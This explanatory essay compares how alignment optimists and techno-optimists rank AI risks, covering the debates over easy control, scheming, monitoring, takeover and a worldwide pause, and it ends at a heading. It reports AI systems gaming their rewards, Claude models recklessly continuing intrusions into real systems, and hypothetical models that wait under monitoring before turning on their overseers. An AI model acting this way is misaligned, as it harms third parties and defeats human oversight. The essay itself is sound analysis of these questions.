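# Which AI risks the optimists rank first: alignment optimists, techno-optimists and the authors of "AI as Normal Technology"

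## Who the optimists are and how to read a risk ranking

Alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to act as its developer or user intends. For two decades, some researchers have warned that alignment may fail once AI systems become more capable than people, and that the systems could then permanently take power from humanity, an outcome they call AI takeover. Alignment optimists expect alignment to succeed with ordinary effort and methods much like today's. They still see dangers in AI. Depending on the writer, the main danger is a terrorist using a capable chatbot, a government that nobody can ever vote out, an economy that leaves most people behind, or a Chinese lead over the United States.

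Optimism about alignment has gained ground. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) recounts that in the 2010s many people in the field thought they might have to solve the problem on the first attempt or face extinction. By early 2026 the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit a job in AI safety, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

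### The authors

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are machine-learning researchers. Belrose works on interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model do. The research index ML Anthology lists Belrose's papers up to 2026, including one written with Pope. In late 2023, when Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, the two launched a website called AI Optimists with an essay titled *AI is easy to control*.

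Matthew Barnett writes about the economics of AI and co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In recent online comments, Barnett describes working openly to speed up AI and calls human extinction a small but credible risk. Barnett also acknowledges that the company gives its founders a financial stake in such views, but says the views came before the company.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that it will spread over decades, and that people can stay in charge of it without a technical breakthrough or drastic policy. A normal technology can still have major effects, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

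Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, and made the case for techno-optimism in a widely read 2023 essay. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. David Sacks is a venture capitalist whom Donald Trump picked in December 2024 to advise the White House on AI and cryptocurrency. LeCun and Sacks both worry a lot about who will control AI.

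### Terms

An aligned chatbot, asked to summarize a lease, does so without making up a clause. The definition doesn't require the intention behind a request to be good, so a model that carefully lists likely dissidents for a secret police force is aligned with the secret police. Much of what the optimists fear comes from AI that does what its users ask.

Misalignment risk is the risk of harm from an AI that acts against the intent of those who built or use it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. Its designers meant no harm, but they set the wrong goal by rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets, without finishing the race. The extreme case that people worry about is a takeover by a far more capable system.

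Misuse is harm from an AI that does what a malicious user wants. For example, a criminal might have a model write a phishing email, which tricks an employee into handing over a password. The model may be unable to tell that request from a marketing department's.

A systemic risk is a broad social harm that no single AI system causes. For example, if people start asking chatbots for the news, newspapers could lose their readers and local papers could close, even if every answer the chatbots gave was accurate and useful. Centralization means that a few people or companies control AI and the power it gives, as when one company's software agent runs on almost every phone and laptop.

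These categories overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power as a systemic risk, alongside inequality, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding, while Pope treats centralization as a separate worry. If they name "systemic risk" and he names "centralization", their views may be more alike than the labels suggest.

### Three reasons to expect control

Belrose and Pope base their argument on how models are trained. A developer can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do to a brain. In training, the developer scores the model's output, calculates which small change to each number would raise the score, makes those changes and repeats the process many times. They argue that this process, called gradient descent, makes scheming unlikely, because a secret plot would use circuitry that could otherwise help raise the score, and training would tend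 to remove it.

In an October 2023 debate with Liron Shapira, which Shapira published as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Pope said that alignment was "basically solved". He compared it to car suspension, where a 1960s design would do badly on a modern sports car but nobody doubts that engineers can build the next one. Shapira, who put the chance of doom by 2040 at about half, answered that training on human feedback needs people who can judge the output. If a model proposes a strand of DNA and nobody can tell whether it is dangerous, he said, a person's approval is meaningless. Pope doubted that a model could become that competent in a field without data that would also let people tell good answers from bad ones. This disagreement is central, and experience with models weaker than their judges cannot settle it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, told the publication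 Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman.

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on institutions instead. Greater capability may bring AI systems more power, which may lead people to lose control. Those who fear takeover mostly assume that capable systems will gain power, so they try to make those systems well-behaved. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep capable systems from gaining much power, through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and access limited to what a task requires, all methods that engineers already know. They expect organizations to go along because a poorly controlled system makes costly mistakes. Their main example is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals, because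 one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. After failures like that, hospitals move slowly. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The survey is more than two years old, so it shows how adoption began rather than its current pace.

None of this requires alignment to work well. Narayanan and Kapoor call the training that makes models refuse to help criminals "extremely brittle" and doubt that anyone can fix it, because a harmful request often looks just like a harmless one. They do credit alignment with reducing offensive and biased output, but "alignment optimist" fits them only loosely because their optimism is about control. Unlike Pope's, their case could still hold after a decade of disappointing alignment research.

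Barnett combines arguments from both camps in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), pointing out that GPT-4 already grasped most of the nuances of ordinary morality and expecting every relevant country to regulate AI and hold people liable for the damage it does.

Andreessen bases his argument on what AI is. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he writes that a computer program is "owned by people and controlled by people", and Fortune (2023) quotes his line that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals". This is the weakest of the arguments for control. The boat-racing program wanted nothing either, in any sense Andreessen would accept, yet it did what its designers had not intended. Misalignment requires a system that pursues the wrong target effectively, but the system need not be alive. People may also deliberately build machines that pursue goals hard. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts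 on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, thinks somebody will do so for profit or fame, or just to see what happens.

### What "the main risk" can mean

A writer who calls something the main risk of AI may mean that it is the most likely harm, or that it has the highest expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by how bad it would be. Some people care most about harms that a society could never undo. A philanthropist deciding what to fund should instead ask where the money would prevent the most harm.

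The table applies these four tests to four dangers. The numbers are invented, though the 1 percent for takeover is based on Belrose and Pope's published estimate for extinction. Losses are on a scale where 1,000 means losing everything people value.

| Danger | Probability by 2050 | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Chance of no recovery within a century | Probability after $1 billion of extra prevention | Expected loss averted |
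|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 90% | 0.9% | 1.0 |
| Mass-casualty misuse | 10% | 50 | 5 | 5% | 6% | 2.0 |
| Permanent autocracy | 2% | 400 | 8 | 100% | 1.8% | 0.8 |
| Rising inequality | 70% | 5 | 3.5 | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

Four people could agree on every number in this table and each name a different main risk, because the ranking depends on the measure they use. Inequality is by far the most likely of the four, and takeover the least likely. Ranking by expected loss reverses the order to takeover, autocracy, misuse, inequality. Autocracy is the hardest to reverse, more or less by definition, since the risk here is permanent autocracy. Anyone who takes takeover to mean extinction will want 100 percent there as well. The extra billion does the most good against misuse, where it lowers the probability by four percentage points and, with a loss of 50, reduces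 the expected loss by 2.

The ranking by expected loss can also change with what one counts as a loss. Barnett holds that human extinction would be very bad but would not remove all value from the universe, since AIs might go on to lead worthwhile lives. He adds that preventing a takeover now may only delay humans' loss of control. Someone persuaded by this might put the loss from a takeover at 400 instead of 1,000. The expected loss from takeover would then fall to 4, below autocracy and misuse, even though its probability is unchanged.

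Real disputes depend on the same distinctions. Dalrymple's new estimate is lower than the old one, but Transformer points out that a one-in-twenty chance of extinction could still make AI the biggest threat humanity faces, which is a judgment by expected loss. Pope said in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024) that the public ought to worry more than it does about over-centralization. This is closer to the philanthropist's question because it concerns where more attention is due, and someone could agree without thinking centralization the most likely harm or the worst. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, believes that the risk from misalignment is "very elastic" to how hard people try. If so, the table understates what effort can do. If the billion cut the chance of takeover from 1 percent to 0.5 instead of 0.9, takeover would come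 first in the last column too, with 5 points averted.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not try to put probabilities on outcomes, so nobody can fill in their row. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Calling a risk speculative doesn't change the expected loss, because a 1 percent probability counts the same whatever the reason for it. But it matters for deciding how to spend money, since a study that settled the question might be worth more than another safeguard.

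### Stated, inferred and conditional rankings

Some rankings are explicit. In an essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), Andreessen calls a Chinese victory in the race for AI the "single greatest risk". But the strength of the claim varies with the source. His firm, a16z, summarized the same essay on its website and called the threat of not pursuing dominance in AI only "considerable".

Other rankings have to be inferred from what an author writes about most. This is less reliable, because people may choose a topic because they know it well or think everyone else has missed it. Omissions can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is classified and follows its own logic, but they call it an area of concern, so it would be wrong to read the omission as a low ranking. Similarly, Barnett's long essay against an indefinite pause shows that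 Barnett thinks such a pause is dangerous, but not that Barnett ranks it above every other danger.

Many rankings are also conditional. Narayanan and Kapoor write that systemic risks become "far more important" than catastrophic ones if AI is normal technology. Barnett would accept that an AI catastrophe is worse than a global police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but denies that anyone has shown that it is. Pope's concern about obedient AI assumes that AI obeys. An unconditional ranking has to allow for the chance that the condition is false, and even a small chance can change the order. Suppose the invented 1 percent probability of takeover applies only if alignment is easy, and there is a 10 percent chance that alignment is hard, in which case the probability of takeover is 20 percent. The overall probability is then (0.9 × 1 percent) + (0.1 × 20 percent), or 2.9 percent.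 With the other rows unchanged, takeover now has an expected loss of 29, more than the other three dangers together.

The word "easy" can also mislead. Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that a simple technical method of controlling AI exists, but he still expects a takeover because nobody has to use it. A low estimate of takeover risk therefore requires either that all developers use the method or that defenses can handle the systems of those who don't.

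## Belrose and Pope: AI takeover at one percent, with misuse left out of the estimate

When Belrose and Pope launched their website in November 2023, they put the chance that future AI drives humanity extinct at about 1 percent. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes them calling this "a tail risk worth considering", though they didn't see it as the main danger the world faces.

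Pope gave different figures at different times. In the October 2023 debate that Shapira published, he put "P(Doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, at 4 percent. In February 2024 Oregon State University reported his estimate for "pure AI doom" as below 1 percent. He may have meant different things by the two phrases, since the first came up in an exchange about bad actors and the word "pure" suggests an AI acting on its own. The difference matters because a 4 percent risk implies four times the expected loss of a 1 percent risk. All of these estimates date from the months when GPT-4 was the main model under debate, and they show what Belrose and Pope thought then.

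Belrose added in the discussion under Byrnes's post that the 1 percent "excludes misuse-flavored failure modes". So if a terrorist gets an obedient model to design a pandemic that kills everyone, that doesn't count toward the 1 percent.

The estimate therefore ranks takeover low without ranking any risk first. Someone who accepts it can still consider misuse far more or far less dangerous than takeover. Belrose and Pope discuss what they fear more in other writing, where Belrose argues that a worldwide pause on AI could end in tyranny and Pope argues that AI tends to centralize power.

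### The argument for easy control

Belrose and Pope begin by comparing training an AI to raising a child. Parents and teachers can't adjust a child's brain directly, so they work from the outside, with role models, rewards and punishments. Belrose and Pope think these crude methods work strikingly well, since most people grow up reasonably decent. But the methods are unreliable, and a rebellious child may do the opposite of what a parent asks. AI developers have better tools, which adjust a neural network from the inside, so Belrose and Pope call the network a "white box" and the brain a "black box".

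The most important of these tools is gradient descent. If a model flatters its users, the developer can score flattering answers lower without understanding why the model flatters or where in the network the behavior comes from. Gradient descent then changes whatever parts of the network produced the flattery. Belrose and Pope expect it to work the same way on a secret plot.

A few months later, Belrose and Pope returned to secret plots in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which disputed an argument that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had examined in a long report. The argument is that a schemer, meaning an AI that feigns good behavior while it plans to gain power, could have almost any ultimate goal, because almost any goal gives it a reason to play along during training. An AI that isn't scheming needs benign goals, and there are far fewer of those. So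 if training lands on a set of goals that scores well, those goals will probably be a schemer's.

Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. There are vastly more ways to memorize a set of examples than to learn the pattern behind them, yet networks do generalize. Counting the possibilities is of little use without knowing which ones training favors. Carlsmith welcomed the challenge and said experiments were the most promising source of evidence on scheming in any case.

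Belrose and Pope also argue that AI is easier to control because developers can experiment on it. Unlike a psychologist, who can't raise the same child twice, a developer can save a copy of a model, run a test, erase the model's memory of it and try another, in as many simulated situations as the budget allows. The model can't adapt to the tests because it keeps no memory of them, and the developer controls all its inputs.

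Belrose and Pope also hold that human values can't be very complex, because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. Science can be more complex, they say, because specialists divide the work. Language models could already judge complicated moral cases well in 2023. An increasingly capable model should therefore take on decent values well before it could overpower anyone, and they expect it will then want to help people preserve those values.

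The last step concerns systems more capable than people. Belrose and Pope write that "each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next generation", and that this can probably go on indefinitely. In the debate with Shapira, Pope added that an overseer can be less intelligent than the system it oversees. On his account of the brain, a fairly simple "steering system" rewards a much smarter "learning system", and this produces human values.

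Most of the forecast depends on this last step. With GPT-4, developers already had most of the advantages in the earlier steps, and few critics denied them. If ten generations of models lie between GPT-4 and one that could take over the world, and each generation has a 99 percent chance of aligning its successor, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent. To keep the chance of any failure to 1 percent, each generation would have to succeed 99.9 percent of the time.

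These numbers are invented, and the calculation overstates the risk in at least one way, since developers might notice a failure and retrain the model before it did any damage. Still, a forecast of 1 percent needs an argument that failures are either very rare or easy to catch.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long among the most pessimistic organizations in the field, answered within days and admitted he had only skimmed the essay. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, complains that Belrose and Pope confuse an AI that cares about what humans want with one that can figure it out, which nobody ever disputed a capable AI could do.

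Soares uses birth control as an example. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, yet those descendants invented contraception. People know what selection favored, but they care about other things. Soares compares taking comfort from well-behaved models to watching squirrels breed and concluding that they would never invent birth control, however smart they became. Squirrels aren't smart enough to invent it now, so their behavior isn't evidence either way about what smarter squirrels would do.

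Soares also argues that having all the numbers in a network is a long way from understanding them, and that researchers who do understand them will probably learn how to make the network more capable before they learn how to align it. He adds that first theories tend to fail somewhere. Newton's mechanics passed many tests but turned out to be wrong at very high energies. The first theory of how an AI's motives behave once it has a real chance to seize power will face the same kind of test, and if it fails, there may be nobody left to correct it.

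Pope replied in the comments with some irritation. He said Soares had answered an argument about white boxes that nobody had made. He and Belrose never claimed that people understand what goes on inside networks, only that an optimizer with access to a system's insides controls it better than one without. He called the evolutionary analogy about as useful as studying dairy products to learn about cheesy humor, because the things in biological evolution that explain birth control have no counterpart in machine learning. He said the point about values was that an aligned AI should arrive before one that could destroy civilization, because human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions.

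Pope is right about the white box, because gradient descent works whether or not anyone understands the network. Soares misses this in his first objection. The dispute over caring is harder to settle. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-4 shows that it understands a task and also carries it out, and that people would take the same behavior in a helpful stranger as some sign of goodwill. That seems fair. But Soares, too, expects models to behave well while they are weak and in familiar situations, so their good behavior there is weak evidence for either view over the other.

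### Systems smarter than their judges

Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, conceded much more in the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Marks agreed that developers have all these advantages over parents, that evolution is in many ways a misleading comparison, and that AI systems should be able to imitate human value judgments. Marks was also "very optimistic" about language models not much smarter than the smartest humans, but worried about far more capable systems. These would behave well in the laboratory and then operate in the world, where they would deal largely with other AIs and people could not easily watch them.

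The first problem Marks raises is that when people score a model's answers, training favors answers that look good to them, whether or not the answers are good. If a subtle error leads the scorers to give a higher mark, gradient descent will strengthen whatever produced the error. Decent values learned early on don't solve this, because training on those scores keeps working against them.

The second problem concerns the goals a model learns. Suppose a model knows that its overseers reward it by pressing a thumbs-up button, and throughout training they press it exactly when they are happy. The training data fit two goals equally well, so the model might learn to value either happy people or pressed buttons. Marks thinks either problem could appear quite suddenly, because a model gains nothing by trying to trick its overseers until it is capable enough to do it well.

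This is a better objection to the white box argument than Soares's, and Pope's answer to Soares doesn't address it. Gradient descent can move a model's behavior in whatever direction the developer picks, but somebody still has to know which direction is right. The better gradient descent works, the more faithfully the model will reproduce the scorers' mistakes.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticized the argument that alignment can pass down a chain of model generations. He agrees that it works if each generation is really aligned with the one before. But developers might manage only something weaker, in which monitoring and audits stop a new model from causing a catastrophe while people get useful work out of it. That protection doesn't carry over to the next generation. Every model smarter than a human could be doing useful work under monitoring while waiting for a task that no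 human can check, and then turn on its overseers.

Greenblatt had some hope, because models of roughly human ability might quickly do a great deal of safety research, which could help people prepare for smarter ones. But Greenblatt thought the human-level models would also pose around a 15 percent risk of existential catastrophe on the default path, because companies would run huge numbers of them at high speed. Marks guessed that this was the biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope, and asked them for an argument about the handover beyond a feeling that trial and error should work.

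Byrnes doubts that the most powerful AI will be a language model. He studies what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the mental work people do), which would keep changing its own connections as it thinks. A person can work out something new about string theory while lying in bed, so choosing what such a system sees would give people little control over it. No one could repeat an experiment on it exactly, because even reading the morning paper would change it slightly. People can also carry a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, so Byrnes doubts that training would remove one from a brain-like machine. He asked Belrose and Pope to promise to disavow the essay if powerful AI turned out to be trained in a meaningfully different way.

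Belrose flatly refused, saying that the arguments apply wherever developers use some kind of white-box optimization. Developers could let a system learn for a while in various environments as part of the experiment. They could also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language, or roll it back to an earlier state. Belrose conceded that learning on the job makes a system less stable, but argued that the instability should hurt its abilities as well as its alignment, and that somebody would have to show that alignment suffers much more. Belrose also asked why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to erase all secret desires.

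On experiments, Belrose has the better of this. Marks's worry is more pressing than Byrnes's as long as the leading systems descend from language models, and it would apply to a brain-like machine too. Byrnes himself says that, for AI trained much as today's is, he finds many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible. (He finds the pessimists' claims plausible as well.)

### Builders who skip the method

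Byrnes would reject the 1 percent estimate even if an easy way to control AI existed, because somebody would fail to use it. Some people would be after profit or fame, and others would decide that it is wrong to build only servile machines with no aspirations of their own. Others would trust a guardrail that doesn't work, and a few see AI as the next step in evolution and don't mind if humanity goes extinct. He therefore expects a world with both well-supervised AIs and AIs that ruthlessly seek power.

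What happens next depends on regulation, the offense-defense balance (whether AI helps attackers or defenders more), and other factors. Byrnes leans toward pessimism and thinks reasonable people can disagree, but he doesn't believe anyone who thinks it through carefully can arrive at 1 percent.

Belrose responded that the estimate excluded misuse, so on that view Byrnes's rogue builders fell outside it. But "misuse" here covers two different cases. A fanatic who builds an AI to wipe out humanity, and succeeds, has misused it. When a company ignores good practice and loses control of its model, the harm comes from misalignment, because nobody got what they wanted. Byrnes made the same distinction to another commenter and called the second case a "catastrophic accident".

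If the 1 percent leaves out careless builders as well as malicious ones, it covers only takeovers by AI that competent people built with reasonable care. The total chance of a takeover, which is what matters for deciding how worried to be, could then be several times higher without contradicting Belrose and Pope.

Belrose argued that good people have kept bad people more or less under control for millennia, and took this as strong evidence that good AIs will be able to do the same with rogue ones. Belrose found the evidence mixed on whether offense or defense has the advantage, but "weakly" expected defense to come out ahead, "mainly through centralization-of-power effects".

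Pope had made a more specific version of the argument against Shapira. He said that an AI gets superpowers from computing power, not from misalignment. A defender with a million times more computing power could search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that make the attacker's AI malfunction completely. Since most people don't want to die, Pope expects them to put far more computing power behind aligned AI than any lone villain could find, and he thinks the villain would get "completely steamrolled".

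In the comments, a critic cited the conquistadors and several close calls with nuclear war, and put the odds closer to fifty-fifty. Belrose answered that human history points to a much lower chance of doom from any one actor. Another commenter asked whether the transatlantic slave trade was evidence that good people often fail to contain bad ones.

History is a fair place to start, but everyone in it had human abilities, and nobody could copy themselves. Pope's argument also works best against an attacker who has to defeat the defenders' AI directly, which someone releasing a pathogen doesn't have to do. The defenders would need vaccines and protective equipment, and more computing power would help only if they could use it to produce them in time.

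The appeal to centralization is also awkward. Belrose expects defense to win mostly because power will be concentrated, which is what worries Pope. If a few well-resourced actors protect everyone from terrorists with AI, people depend more on those actors behaving well as they become safer from the terrorists. So if Belrose and Pope rank misuse low for this reason, they have to rank concentrated power higher.

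### The evidence of 2026

The results that best fit the optimists' view came from Anthropic in May 2026. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained some of the company's older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehavior fell to roughly zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own, even though giving advice is a very different task from resisting temptation. Documents explaining how Claude ought to behave, and why, also helped. This is roughly what we would expect if Pope is right that values are easy to learn and to connect to decisions.

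The same researchers also tried the shortcut of training on cases that resembled the test. The models scored better on the test but did no better in separate audits. Gradient descent had fixed only what the researchers measured, which is a mild form of the problem Marks described. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often work only in narrow settings. If developers at a leading company still have this trouble with their own models, "basically solved" was too strong.

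Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a setup mistake gave the models internet access. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models dismissed signs that the targets were real and recklessly continued the task. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing in these four cases.

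The incident doesn't fit either side of the 2023 argument especially well. The models didn't conceal what they were doing, which is consistent with Belrose and Pope's view that scheming is unlikely. But their case relied on developers having full control over what a model sees, and here the testers lost that control through an ordinary configuration error. Soares had predicted trouble from AIs that could tell a simulation from the real world, whereas these models had evidence that they were in the real world and carried on as if they weren't. Their behavior was more like that of the boat that circled for points than a coup, although it involved other people's systems.

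In October 2026, the independent evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Low risk in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that alignment is easy, because models that can't yet do catastrophic damage would look safe even if alignment were hard.

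Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two or three years and that the AI companies' plans for aligning it might work, according to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. But Irving sees no compelling evidence that those plans will still work when AI goes from human-level to superhuman. In 2023, Marks had asked Belrose and Pope for an argument about that same step. Without one, a developer can reasonably hope that alignment will hold but has little basis for putting the chance of disaster as low as 1 percent.

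## Belrose and Barnett: a worldwide pause as a route to permanent tyranny

If nobody can show that alignment will still hold for superhuman systems, the obvious response is to stop before anyone builds one. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. That September, writers debated the idea of a pause on the EA Forum, the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists their essays, of which Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) drew the most comments.

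Belrose thinks governments probably can't agree on a worldwide pause, and that a partial one would do harm. Even if they did agree, the pause would need a global authority strong enough to enforce it. Belrose thinks this would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, "itself an existential risk" (one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future).

### Harms of a partial pause

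Alignment researchers learn by trying a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. During a pause they could do this only with GPT-4 or something weaker, and Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well. As evidence, Belrose points to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study. They wrote theory and argued online instead, and Belrose considers much of that work useless or misleading.

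This objection has aged fairly well. Anthropic's security incidents of 2026 showed that a capable model may dismiss signs that its surroundings are real, and it is hard to see how anyone could have learned that from GPT-4. But a short pause might not have slowed alignment research much. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked a handful of alignment researchers in 2023, they said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4.

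Belrose also expects development to move to countries with looser rules. If only the United States and some allies paused, the least careful researchers could join labs elsewhere, perhaps remotely. Illegal labs could rent computers abroad, and other governments would see a chance to get ahead. The pausing countries might even be tempted to go to war to stop that development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist about AI, had already written that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

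Finally, Belrose argues that a pause would raise the chance of a fast takeoff, in which one AI or a handful suddenly become far more capable. Belrose thinks "almost all the catastrophic misalignment risk" comes from such jumps. Belrose and Pope hope that each generation of models can help align the next, but that depends on capabilities growing in small steps. After a big jump, the new model may be smarter than its developers and all their trusted AIs combined.

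### The hardware arithmetic

The jump would come from computer chips. The main proposals in 2023 would have stopped developers from training stronger models but let chipmakers keep improving their chips. Most AI models are trained on graphics processing units (GPUs), and the GPU computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continues through a pause of *t* years, a dollar will buy 2^(*t*/2.5) times as much computing power when the pause ends. Belrose gives the results for pauses of ten and twenty years.

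| Length of pause | Doublings | Computing per dollar at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| 1 year | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| 5 years | 2 | 4 times |
| 10 years | 4 | 16 times |
| 20 years | 8 | 256 times |

If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use all the hardware improvement that had built up during it. This accumulated improvement is called the hardware overhang. It would be only about 15 percent after the six months that the open letter asked for, so it is a concern only if the pause is long.

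Even for a long pause, the calculation assumes a lot. Chipmakers would have to keep up their old pace after losing many of their AI customers. Governments would have to leave chips unrestricted, but Barnett's understanding in 2026 was that most pause advocates want to limit AI companies' supply of GPUs. Governments would also have to end the pause abruptly. Belrose accepts that a gradual ending would help but doubts that politicians would manage one.

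The arithmetic also measures computing rather than capability. Belrose argues elsewhere in the essay that sudden jumps are unlikely by default, because capability follows a power law and each doubling of computing brings a smaller gain. But the same power law would also soften the jump caused by an overhang. If a model's error rate falls with the 0.05 power of computing (an illustrative figure), 16 times the computing cuts it by only 13 percent. Belrose could reply that developers would get ten years of hardware gains within months, and that this speed makes oversight hard.

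Better algorithms could matter more than chips. Barnett cites an estimate that in computer vision, the computing needed for a given result halved about every nine months. At that rate, ten years would bring a gain of roughly 10,000 times, or about 160,000 times when combined with the gain from chips. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause as money and talent go to other industries. If Heninger is right, a pause would slow AI progress more than Belrose thinks.

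### Barnett's argument, premise by premise

Belrose's essay has only a few lines on tyranny and refers readers to Barnett for the argument. Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm but argued against an indefinite one, meaning legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose such restrictions.

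Barnett's first premise is that a temporary pause can become a lasting one. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, then decided to close every plant. Bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. Some moratoriums end quickly, like the voluntary one in 1974 on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and the one in 2014 on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

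Barnett expects an AI pause to go the same way if regulators demand proof of safety before they lift it. Nobody knows how to prove that a system isn't scheming. The overhang would also grow every year, so ending the pause would look more and more dangerous.

The next premise is that countries would have enormous incentives to cheat on a pause. Governments have repeatedly failed to get rid of tax havens because being one is profitable. Barnett thinks a country that developed advanced AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

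Violating an international ban would also get cheaper over time. Barnett suggests, based on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, that developers could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. If the ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase in seven to ten years at that rate. Stopping algorithms from improving would require policing what researchers tell each other.

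Barnett concludes that "plausibly" only a global police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades, but admits that this is uncertain. To illustrate such a state, Barnett borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which everyone must wear a collar with cameras and microphones that report to monitoring stations. The damage might outlast the pause. Barnett notes that more than thirty years after German reunification, people in the former East are still more likely to vote for socialist politicians.

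The last premise is that the case for an AI catastrophe is too weak to justify risking permanent tyranny. Barnett compares pause advocates to Bertrand Russell, who was a pacifist in the First World War. In the 1940s, Russell decided that the only way to avoid nuclear annihilation was to threaten Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government. He later gave up the idea, and the annihilation he feared didn't happen. Instead of a pause, Barnett prefers compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licenses for deploying powerful systems.

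### Police state or chip controls

Heninger replies to Belrose and Barnett that societies have stopped technologies before without anything so dramatic. Someone told in 1978 that no nuclear power plant begun after that year would open in the United States until 2023 might have predicted a war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state. Instead, regulators kept adding requirements until new plants became unprofitable. Heninger concedes that the dates are a little unfair, since construction of the 2023 plant began in 2013. Other industries continued to progress, and reactor research slowed even in countries where the American rules didn't apply.

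AI Impacts points to the supply chain for advanced chips, where several stages depend on one or a few companies. Leading AI models also need a lot of expensive computing, which is fairly easy to track. A government that controls those companies and the largest data centers could enforce a pause without making people wear cameras. The United States can also enforce its laws abroad, as it did when Swiss police arrested officials of the football federation FIFA at the US Justice Department's request.

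Not all the precedents are comforting. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them. A country without nuclear power can get electricity in other ways, but if Barnett is right about growth, nothing else can replace AI. Heninger answers that politicians don't know they will get the promised riches, only that somebody is promising them. This answer was more convincing in 2023. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes Donald Trump's plan in 2026 as aiming for American "dominance" in AI through rapid development and export, so at least one government is acting as if it believes the promise.

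Whether a pause would need a police state depends mostly on how long it has to last. Most of Heninger's examples cover about fifty years. In the 2023 essay, Barnett expects that a pause would plausibly need a police state after a few decades. But according to Heninger, Barnett has also argued that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for fifty years, and that a thousand-year pause would take something more dramatic. Heninger doubts that a police state would do better than a normal institution even over a thousand years, because each generation has to persuade the next to keep it. That seems right for past regimes, though a state with very good surveillance might need less persuasion.

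Chip controls work only while training a dangerous model takes a huge data center, and Barnett's cost figures suggest that this won't last forever. The controls could still give alignment researchers a few decades without requiring a world government. Barnett's argument is much stronger against a permanent ban on AI.

### Weighing tyranny against takeover

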